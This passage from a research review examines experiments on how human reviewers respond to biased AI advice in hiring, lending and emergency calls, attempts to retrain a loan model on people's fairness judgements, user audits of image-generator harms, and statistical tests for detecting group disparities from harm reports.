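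The law doesn't settle which of these arrangements is fair. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that the right to a clear explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't address differences between the explanations given to different groups. A lender could send letters that each seem clear enough to comply and still give women the wrong reasons more often than men.

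## Experiments on human reviewers given biased advice

Human oversight is supposed to work even when nobody explains the AI's advice, because the reviewer can reject it. Three large experiments tested this by giving people biased recommendations and comparing their choices with those of people who had fair advice or none. Reviewers mostly ignored the advice in one experiment and followed it closely in another. In the third, their response depended on the wording.

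### A fair and a discriminatory system for 1,411 professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as job and loan applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to repay. This gave reviewers real results to try to predict. On average, applicants completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

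The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system on these results. The "fair" system used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" system also used sex and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair system and 477 with the generic one. Both systems graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic they used, so everyone with AI saw a simple explanation. Those with the generic system read a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

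The researchers measured discrimination by estimating how much an applicant's sex or nationality changed the chance of being chosen when both applicants had the same age, education, income and interview score. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the fuller account of the study, estimates that reviewers without AI chose a woman over an otherwise identical man 54.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. Before making any choices, 51% of all the professionals had said they preferred men, so reviewers' stated preferences may be a poor guide to what they do.

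The reviewers without AI also preferred applicants from their own country. German reviewers chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, and Italian reviewers did so about 51% of the time. These figures come from combining two of the published estimates.

### Followed equally, but hardly at all

The researchers had expected the professionals to follow the fair system more often than the generic one, but they followed both equally. Their behavior was closer to indifference than to blind trust. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

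Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. But reviewers also did badly without AI, choosing applicants who performed no better than applicants picked at random. The characteristics in the researchers' model explained only about 3% of the variation in the reviewers' choices. It is hard to guess from someone's age and income how many sums they can do in five minutes, and some participants may not have tried very hard.

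Following the advice would have led to higher repayments. With the generic system, the applicants the bankers chose repaid 110 points on average, while those the system recommended repaid 120. However, the researchers trained the systems on the same 528 applicants and had no separate test group, so this advantage may be exaggerated.

Even weak advice changed a small bias. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. The generic system moved choices towards men, but the two publications differ on how far. The shorter one reports that a bias against women replaced the bias against men. The longer one reports this for male reviewers, and elsewhere that both systems reduced gender discrimination. Both chart these effects without giving the estimates, so the safest conclusion is that the generic system favoured men and reviewers' choices shifted a few percentage points in that direction.

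The generic system also made reviewers less likely to choose Italians, and this effect was larger among Italian reviewers, who hadn't been biased against Italians without AI. The fair system left German reviewers' bias against Italians unchanged. It isn't clear why advice that ignored both sex and nationality would remove the preference for women but not the bias against Italians. There may have been little nationality bias to remove, since the average effect across both countries wasn't statistically significant without AI. The preference for women was also small, and was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, so chance may explain part of the difference.

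The researchers also tested whether fair advice could help prejudiced reviewers discriminate more precisely, by giving them an accurate baseline from which to mark down applicants they disliked. They found no sign of this, since reviewers' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. The paper's conclusion that reviewers overrode the fair system to favour the applicants they preferred is therefore a little misleading, because reviewers acted on their preferences no more than they would have without the system.

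Reviewers rated the two systems as equally fair, despite the warning about the generic one. An employer that surveys its reviewers about a tool's fairness could therefore get the same answers for a fair tool and a discriminatory one. How much reviewers said they had relied on the AI also didn't predict how often they followed its advice.

### What the professionals said about their employers

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, all volunteers, and held workshops with seven of them. The interviewees generally saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some interviewees would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

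Most didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems. In the main survey, by contrast, 71% of participants said their employer had a diversity policy. But a workforce diversity policy may be little help to a loan officer deciding whether to overrule a credit score.

Interviewees believed they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. One said they could depart from a system's risk assessment after speaking to a customer if they had a good justification. Others wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers can't learn whether they are right to trust their own judgement.

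These interviews suggest that a reviewer can have formal authority to disagree and still see no reason to use it. But 13 volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, and the experiment didn't vary company policy. Its participants earned money by choosing applicants who performed well, so even those who cared about fairness had a reason to put performance first.

### Résumé screening with racially biased advice

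Wilson, Sim and colleagues found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people followed biased advice much more closely. They had 528 members of the US public screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers exclude rounds in which someone wasn't paying attention. All the candidates were men. A language model had written the work histories, and the researchers used 40 other people's ratings to select histories of similar quality. The candidates' names and their membership in student and community groups indicated their race.

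Each participant completed one round without AI, one with neutral advice, one with moderately biased advice and one with severely biased advice. The neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models ranked white candidates highly. They copied those rates for some participants and reversed them for others. The severely biased advice recommended both qualified candidates of one race and neither of the other.

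Participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always had to take two of one race and one of the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants chose two white candidates and one non-white candidate.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
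| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias, as in real models | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90.4% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Severe bias, against stereotypes | 0% | 9.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices closely matched the AI's rates, with no statistically significant difference. When the bias was severe, they departed significantly from the advice but still mostly followed it.

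If participants choose two white candidates in 90.4% of rounds and one in the rest, they select 95% of the qualified white candidates and 55% of the qualified non-white ones. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that they rejected 90% of non-white candidates. This calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives a parity ratio of 0.58. For the moderate bias in high-status jobs, the ratio is 0.71. Both are below the four-fifths threshold, although participants with no advice treated the groups about equally.

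The design gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so someone who couldn't decide between them could use the recommendation as a tiebreaker without choosing a worse employee. Participants also saw each level of bias only once, so a pattern was hard to spot. The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice can decide close cases, but it can't show whether people would follow the AI in rejecting a clearly better candidate.

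Participants could think poorly of the advice and still be influenced by it. Among those who said the recommendations hadn't been important to their decisions, severe bias that matched stereotypes changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias against stereotypes changed them by 49 points. People may find it easier to resist a familiar kind of bias, though the evidence for this is an exploratory analysis of smaller groups.

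The University of Washington's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), interprets the 90% figure as a sign that some awareness of bias held participants back slightly. The researchers asked participants about the quality and importance of the advice, but not whether they had noticed a racial pattern, so the remaining 10% could just as well reflect ordinary disagreement about the candidates.

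### Taking an implicit-bias test first

Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the others afterwards. The test measured how quickly they sorted together words and pictures related to race and social status. Faster sorting of "white" with "high status", for example, counts as a sign of an unconscious association. Some employers use such tests in bias training.

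Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%. Participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status jobs.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks had a significantly different effect in high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The estimate also averages over all kinds of advice, including no advice, and the researchers report no significant evidence that the test changed how participants responded to biased advice. The test might have made them think about stereotypes without making them more sceptical of the AI. Participants' test scores didn't predict their decisions either.

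### Telling people what to do, or only flagging a risk

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) changed the wording of the advice. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants decided whether to send medical help or the police. They told participants to call the police only if the man might become violent.

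The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or white and whether the summary described him as Muslim. Some participants got no AI advice. Others got advice from an unbiased language model or from one that suggested calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The researchers created this bias by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 2,000 short sentences.

The advice was either prescriptive or descriptive. Prescriptive advice was a recommendation to call for police or medical help. Descriptive advice was only a flag that appeared if the model detected a risk of violence in the call; otherwise, participants saw no flag.

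The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means a man's race or religion made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police when the man was Black or Muslim. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Advice | Clinicians: Black men | Clinicians: Muslim men | Others: Black men | Others: Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
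| Biased recommendation | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians would call the police for 40 of 100 white men, they would call the police for about 51 of 100 Black men in the same situation. The biased recommendations affected clinicians and other participants similarly, so clinical experience offered no clear protection.

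A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a biased flag had no significant effect. The flags prevented this harm mainly because participants ignored them. Flags had no significant effect on people without clinical training, even when the model was unbiased. Clinicians did respond to unbiased flags, which increased their odds of calling the police by 57%. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged too many calls.

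A flag may let experts reject bad advice and still use good advice, but the evidence comes from only one group of 80 clinicians given unbiased flags and another of 79 given biased ones. The calls were also fictional, with no later events to show whether a man had become violent, so the experiment couldn't measure whether clinicians used the flags well.

The advantage of flags over recommendations is also better established for religion than for race. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals shows a significant difference between the two wordings for Muslim men, among both clinicians and other participants. The differences for Black men are in the same direction but could be due to chance. The calculation does support the finding that people followed biased recommendations much more than biased flags.

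Participants may also have hidden any biases of their own, because the summaries stated the man's race outright and one described him as "a practicing Muslim". Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have produced more bias in the group without AI.

### Why a test may differ from a job

The professionals in Europe barely followed the AI, while the American participants followed it closely. This could be because the professionals knew more about hiring and lending, but the tasks were also very different. The American participants chose between equally qualified people and had no warning about bias. The professionals saw separate grades for four characteristics if they used the fair system, or six if they used the generic one. They knew whether their system used sex and nationality, and they had little idea who would be good at sums. Warnings might explain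 why the professionals relied so little on the generic system, but they relied just as little on the fair one.

The stakes were small in both experiments. In the European one, always following the generic system would have earned a recruiter less than €1 extra on average, and a banker less than 50 cents. Wilson and colleagues paid everyone $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Nobody had to defend a decision to a manager or a rejected applicant, and no applicant lost a real job or loan. Reviewers might check the advice more carefully if they could face a discrimination complaint, or follow it more closely if they could lose their jobs over a bad loan.

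The experiments were also too short to show how years of using a tool affect reviewers. Each person made 12 decisions in Europe, four in the résumé test and eight in the emergency test. Over time, reviewers may learn where a tool goes wrong. They may also stop checking it, because, according to the EDPS, people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails in an obvious way.

Testing real decisions would avoid many of these problems, but Aylin Caliskan, one of the résumé researchers, says in the University of Washington press release that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns. An advantage of invented applicants is that researchers can make two of them identical except for race or sex.

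### Which ways of organising oversight have evidence behind them

The three experiments compared only a few of the many oversight designs available to organisations. The EDPS recommends or discusses most of the others in its 2025 guidance.

| Design | Did these experiments compare it with an alternative? | Result or source of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave sex and nationality out of the advice | Yes, Gaudeul and colleagues | The preference for women disappeared, but German reviewers' bias against Italians remained |
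| Flag a risk instead of recommending an action | Yes, Adam and colleagues | Biased advice lost its influence, but people without clinical training ignored sound advice too |
| Take an implicit-bias test first | Yes, Wilson and colleagues | Inconclusive |
| Train reviewers on the system's failures | No | Recommended by the EDPS |
| Decide before seeing the advice | No | Suggested by the EDPS |
| Allow more time | No | Recommended by the EDPS |
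| Give reviewers authority to disagree | No, all participants had it | Recommended by the EDPS |
| Monitor reliance and overrides | No | Recommended by the EDPS and by Gaudeul and colleagues |
| Add a second reviewer | No | Recommended by the EDPS |

The evidence is better for changing the advice than for training the reviewer. A flag is a reasonable choice if an organisation suspects that its tool is biased and trusts its reviewers to decide without the tool. If the tool is sound and the reviewers are prejudiced, a flag could make outcomes worse by reducing the tool's influence.

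Having reviewers decide before they see the advice is meant to stop it from shaping their judgement. The EDPS mentions radiology, where some clinicians form a view before seeing the AI's. But in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone first judged the applicants without the AI and still over-relied on it afterwards. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may have reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

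Recording the first decision is useful even if it doesn't change the final one. Suppose loan officers initially approve 55 of 100 women and 55 of 100 men, then approve 45 women and 58 men after seeing the advice. The bank can see that the advice led its officers to approve fewer women and more men, which it couldn't learn from the final decisions alone. Recording a first decision takes extra time, and the EDPS suggests asking for one only when a task isn't urgent.

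The EDPS recommends training reviewers by explaining a system's limits, showing them examples of its failures and telling them which kinds of error do the most harm. It cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. That may work well for obvious mistakes, such as a misread date of birth. Training for bias is harder because a wrongly rejected woman's file can look like any other rejection. Telling people about a bias had mixed effects in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues. The effect of the warning in the European experiment can't be isolated, because everyone with the generic system received it.

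Giving reviewers more time might help, but the résumé experiment did not vary the time participants had, which was about a minute for each qualified candidate. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure worsened automation bias. More time can help only if the file contains useful information, and it would have done little for a European professional trying to infer someone's arithmetic ability from their income.

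Giving reviewers the authority to disagree clearly isn't sufficient. Every participant could reject any recommendation without penalty, and the American participants still followed most of the biased ones. That authority may still be necessary, and the EDPS wants organisations to ensure that reviewers don't fear consequences for overriding a recommendation. The interviews suggest that this should include telling reviewers explicitly that company strategy is no reason to accept discrimination.

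A second reviewer can work in sequence, by checking the first reviewer's decision, or in parallel, without knowing that decision. Parallel review seems more promising when the AI's advice is biased, but only if at least one reviewer doesn't see the AI's recommendation. Otherwise the advice may lead both to make the same mistake.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the team behind the European study, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and potential biases. The EDPS recommends external audits of how far reviewers depend on a system, and suggests that organisations with too many decisions to check can review a representative sample. A sample must be large to reveal bias reliably. If a company accepts 44% of women and 60% of men, as in the earlier hiring example, a random sample of 100 women and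 100 men would show a statistically significant gap only about 60% of the time.

The EDPS describes a technique from airport-style security screening as a way to keep reviewers alert. Software inserts images of fictional threats into the X-rays and tells the screeners at once whether they spotted them. An employer could insert invented applications that the tool has wrongly rejected. Because the employer would know the right answers, it could measure reviewers' discernment directly. It could also put a woman's name on half the copies of each application and a man's on the other half, to see whether reviewers correct the mistake equally often for both.

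## Tests of user feedback and reporting

An organisation can retrain a model on people's judgements of its decisions, read their reports to find unknown faults, or count the reports to see whether one group suffers more harm than others. Feedback can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. For example, one clear report may reveal a fault, but even a large number of reports can't show that a lender wrongly refuses women more often than men unless someone also knows how many women and men applied and how readily each group complains.

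### Retraining a loan model on people's judgements

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), Taka, Nakao and colleagues asked 58 people without a background in AI to judge a model's loan decisions. The researchers had trained the model on records of 70,000 past loans, including which borrowers had trouble paying. Participants had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 new applications and could label any number of the decisions fair or unfair. They could also use sliders to change how much weight the model gave each input, and 49 did.

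The researchers then added the judged applications to the training data. They kept the model's decision where the participant had called it fair and reversed it where the participant had called it unfair, so an applicant unfairly refused was now labelled as one to accept. Nobody knew whether these applicants would have repaid, so the model learned from opinions about its decisions rather than from new data on repayment.

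Unlike these participants, the 66 people in a second study saw how their feedback affected the model. The study used a new model that retrained after each piece of feedback, and the screen showed how its accuracy, its parity ratios and a measure of its error-rate gaps had changed. Participants could undo their last change if they disliked the result.

The table shows the results when the researchers pooled everyone's feedback into one model. For marital status and age, the parity ratio compares the groups with the lowest and highest acceptance rates.

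| Model | Accuracy | Parity ratio by sex | By marital status | By age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: original | 66.6% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Study 1: fair and unfair labels | 66.1% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Study 1: unfair labels only | 65.0% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Study 1: labels and input weights | 65.5% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Study 2: original | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Study 2: unfair labels only | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
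| Study 2: unfair labels and input weights | 68.0% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

In the first study, every parity ratio rose slightly and accuracy fell a little. The ratio by sex moved about a third of the way to the four-fifths mark. The clearest gain was for marital status, where the gap in how often the model accepted qualified applicants shrank from 23 percentage points to between 19 and 21. Taka and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the original, so some of these small changes could be ordinary variation from retraining.

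The researchers also trained a separate model on each participant's feedback. In the first study, more than half of the participants improved the parity ratio by sex, but about a quarter worsened it, and most of that quarter also worsened the ratios for marital status and age. Participants' own age, sex and ethnicity didn't predict how their feedback affected the fairness measures.

The results were worse in the second study, even though participants could see the effects of their feedback. Pooled feedback lowered the parity ratios by sex and age whichever way the researchers used it. Taka and colleagues describe the ratio by sex as still fair because it stayed above 0.8, but it did so only in the model trained on labels alone, and fell to 0.78 with input weights. The comparison between the two studies gives no sign that showing people the effects of their feedback helps. It doesn't prove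 that doing so causes harm either, because the studies used different training data and the second model started out fairer.

### Why the feedback did so little for parity

Many participants weren't trying to raise a parity ratio. Before the second study, 31 of the 66 chose a definition of fairness that requires treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, while 25 chose one under which protected groups shouldn't be disproportionately disadvantaged. Someone with the first view could be content with a model that ignores sex and accepts far fewer women.

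In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership than of any other input, mostly to make it count for less. They wanted income to count for more. The researchers suggest that participants may have judged fairness partly by whether an applicant could afford the loan. That is a reasonable concern, but it has no obvious connection with equal acceptance rates.

The sliders were also a poor way to express such views. In XGBoost, the software used to train the model, these weights affect how likely the training procedure is to consider an input, not how much the input counts in a decision. A participant who halved the weight of car ownership might have changed its influence by much less, or hardly at all.

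Participants in the second study each saw how their feedback affected a personal model. The researchers built the pooled model afterwards, so participants could not see that it had a lower parity ratio by sex than the original. Everyone also saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones, sometimes in opposite ways.

Taka and colleagues conclude that marking unfair decisions and adjusting weights "seems to work", but that is too favorable a reading of the second study. Their results better support asking people which inputs and which definition of fairness matter to them, then having a developer adjust the model and check the result. A lender that retrains directly on complaints would need to measure acceptance and error rates for each group after every update, because a quarter or more of the complaints could move those rates in the wrong direction.

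### Finding faults in an image generator

A developer can learn of an unknown fault if just one person notices it, even if people don't agree on a definition of fairness. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to help ordinary users find and report harmful outputs from Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts.

The researchers began by watching 11 people look for harmful images without much help. People often sensed that something was wrong but struggled to say what. One compared images of "rich people" and "poor people", saw that all the poor people were dressed in the same style, and couldn't explain why this was a problem. Seven industry practitioners told them that they needed to know what a user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom. Some also struggled to tell whether other people would see the same harm.

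The website therefore guided users through the process. They could compare the images from two prompts side by side, return to earlier prompts, and browse 50 examples from expert audits. They could also see which groups and harms other users had reported least. The report form asked what they had observed, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. Users could tick a box if the problem concerned their own identity.

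In the main test, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes each on the site and produced 164 reports. About three-quarters of the reports compared two prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the images of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. A developer who checked only the first set might also have missed the problem.

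Side-by-side comparison can also mislead. Suppose a model shows women in half of its images for each of two prompts, and a user sees six images per prompt. The number of women in the two sets will differ by three or more about 15% of the time by chance. Users tried five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, so some of them probably reported differences that would have disappeared with more images. A developer can easily check such a report by generating a few hundred images, so even a report based on weak evidence can be a useful lead.

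Guidance also shaped what people looked for. Those who viewed more worked examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried, but often submitted close variations on the examples. One student who had just seen a comparison of "professional hairstyles" and "unprofessional hairstyles" reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Race and gender made up 69% of the labels for affected groups, even though the site pointed users towards neglected topics. No report carried both the education and disability labels, for instance.

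Deng and colleagues say that users found previously undetected harms. But their study had no comparison group without the website, and they didn't check the reports against what Stable Diffusion's developers already knew. The study provides stronger evidence that people can learn to write usable reports in under an hour.

### What developers needed, and what they fixed

Ten practitioners who evaluate AI systems read the students' reports, and all found them useful, especially the answers about why an image was harmful and to whom. Some also wanted a severity rating and tools for summarising large numbers of reports. The researchers found dozens of reports hard to interpret, perhaps because the form never asked users to imagine a specific use for the images.

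To help sort the reports, 84 paid reviewers checked whether they could understand why each user found the images harmful. On average, 80% of them could. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the reviewers didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of groups that few reviewers belonged to. A company that discards reports most reviewers don't understand could therefore miss the harms it was least likely to think of itself.

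The practitioners only described how they might use such reports in their own jobs. They didn't work on Stable Diffusion as part of the study, and nothing was fixed as a result of it. One said that surprised comments from other users would help a team decide what to fix first, because they predict how people would react on social media. The researchers point out that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people affected.

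Feedback on AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, has led to fixes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes the use of one scribe, Hyperscribe, in ordinary medical practices. Hyperscribe's developers recorded what they did about each problem that clinicians reported and linked these records to the clinicians' 107 comments. In one case, the developers changed the scribe's instructions so that it would distinguish past from current medication orders. The clinician could see that error in a single note and knew what the note should have said, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan can rarely see an error in a single decision or know what the decision should have been.

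### Most people who see an error don't report it

Even experts who can comment easily rarely do. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments on an AI scribe in a large US hospital system. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used it in 50,123 consultations and left written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Most of the doctors (415) never commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments, almost a third.

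That imbalance affected which faults looked common. After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers sorted the rest by topic. Medication errors drew the most comments (72), followed by problems specific to sleep medicine (67). But the sleep comments seem to reflect one specialist who commented often. A hospital that set its priorities by counting comments could put a lot of work into one doctor's difficulties.

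A lack of comments doesn't mean the notes were correct, since doctors can fix an error without reporting it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked notes from three commercial scribes and found verified failures in 28% to 97% of the notes, depending on the standard they applied. Even if the lowest figure held for the hospital's notes, doctors commented on only about one faulty note in 30. The comparison is rough because the consultations were different, the products may have been too, and not every comment was about a fault.

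A developer can still find a fault when the reporting rate is low, because a report from one of those 30 doctors may be enough. The low rate becomes a serious problem when someone uses the number of reports to compare groups.

### What a group's share of the reports can show

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a system harms some groups more often than others. The test compares a group's share of reports of harm with its share of everyone the system affects. If a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and 35% of the people who report a wrongful refusal, it is over-represented by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75.

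Two things can cause over-representation. The group may suffer more harm, or its members may report more readily. Let *h* be the share of all applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses, and *k* the number of reports per wrongful refusal, including mistaken reports. For all applicants together, the number of reports per applicant is *h* × *k*. For the group, it is *h*₁ × *k*₁. Over-representation is the second figure divided by the first:

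over-representation = (*h*₁/*h*) × (*k*₁/*k*)

The first factor is the group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate. The second is its relative reporting rate. The reports show only the product of the two, so estimating the relative risk requires an assumption about the relative reporting rate.

Dai and colleagues show that an upper limit on groups' reporting rates is enough to calculate a minimum relative risk. Suppose no group has a reporting rate more than 25% above average. If a group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least 1.75, its relative risk must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, meaning that the lender wrongly refuses its members at least 40% more often than the average applicant.

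Comparing a group with the average can make a large difference look small, because the average includes the group itself. If women are half of all applicants and have a relative risk of 1.2, men must have a relative risk of 0.8, so women face 1.5 times the men's risk. The size of a group also limits how over-represented it can be. A group that makes up 60% of applicants can't be over-represented by a factor of more than 1.67, even if it sends every report.

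### When the harmed group reports less

An upper limit on reporting protects against blaming a lender because one group complains a lot, but it doesn't help a group that complains too little. If a lender harms a group 1.5 times as often as average, but the group's members report harm at only 0.6 times the average rate, their over-representation is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the group appears to suffer slightly less harm than average.

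Suppose that 10,000 people apply for loans, 2,000 of them from one group, and that the lender wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, including 300 from the group. That is 10% of all applicants and 15% of the group. If 10% of all wrongly refused applicants report it, but only 6% of those in the group do, the lender receives 100 reports, 18 of them from the group. The group then accounts for 20% of applicants and 30% of wrongful refusals, but only 18% of reports.

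More reports wouldn't correct this, because even 10,000 would only make the lender more certain that the group's over-representation was 0.9. The test finds some groups that suffer more harm, but the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that a system treats groups equally.

Small differences at several stages of reporting can produce a relative reporting rate of 0.6. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the stages a harm must pass through to enter a public database. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it, and the database has to pick up the report and count it as relevant. If harms to one group are 10% less likely than average to get through each of the first five stages, the group's relative reporting rate is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59.

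The framework's example of a harm unlikely to be recorded in the databases is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Disclaimers like those in the law school letters could also discourage people from reporting discrimination.

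A lender could measure reporting rates by rechecking a random sample of refusals, whether or not the applicants had complained. But a large enough sample would show the rates of wrongful refusal directly, so the lender wouldn't need the test. Reports would still help the lender decide which groups and which parts of the system to check.

### Testing while reports are still arriving

Reports arrive one at a time, and an organisation wants to raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary statistical test as reports come in makes a false alarm more likely. If the organisation tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of reports, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps growing with further tests. A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check, so people can check after every report without increasing the overall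 risk of a false alarm.

One version that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, and the question is whether it is over-represented by more than a factor of 2, meaning it sends more than 20% of the reports. The stake starts at 1. It is multiplied by 1.4 for each report from the group and by 0.9 for each report from anyone else.

If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is then at most one in ten, however long the reports continue. An organisation that accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore raise one when the stake reaches 10. If it watches 29 groups at once, it has to wait for a stake of 290 to keep the total risk at 10%. A group that actually sent 40% of the reports would typically get there after about 80. (The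 published method also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.)

### Vaccine reports and simulated mortgage complaints

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on a known harm. In 2021, doctors found that COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. The researchers ran the tests on myocarditis reports from a national US database of possible side effects, in the order the reports had arrived.

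They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and began with a threshold of 2. This threshold assumes that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate, so a group that exceeds it must be reporting some real harm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising the threshold to 3 delayed the alarm for the young men by only 19 reports.

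That is impressively fast, although the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis and to divide people by age and sex. Vaccines are also an easier case than loans because health professionals and manufacturers have to report some side effects, so the database doesn't depend only on patients. Doctors can also diagnose myocarditis, whereas someone who is refused a loan can't easily tell whether the refusal was justified.

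The mortgage test was harder, and it used hypothetical reports. Dai and colleagues took real 2019 data on applications to three large US lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were healthy relative to income. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because a healthy debt level is only one sign of a good borrower.

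They then simulated three patterns of complaint. In the first, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those who were struggling did. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, struggling applicants complained most and those with healthy finances least. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, with the flagged group's true relative risk in brackets.

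| Over-representation threshold | Healthy applicants complain most | Everyone refused complains | Struggling applicants complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups did have a higher risk on average, even when most complaints came from people who didn't count as harmed. But a small increase in the threshold can require many times more reports. A quicker test was less reliable. With a threshold of 1.6 and complaints mostly from struggling applicants, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

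The simulation also shows how hard it is to choose a limit on over-reporting. When everyone who was refused complained, one group's relative reporting rate was 2.3, far above the 1.25 in the earlier example, because its members had more refusals that didn't count as harm and complained about those too. For such a group, an over-representation of 1.75 would be consistent with a relative risk of only 0.76.

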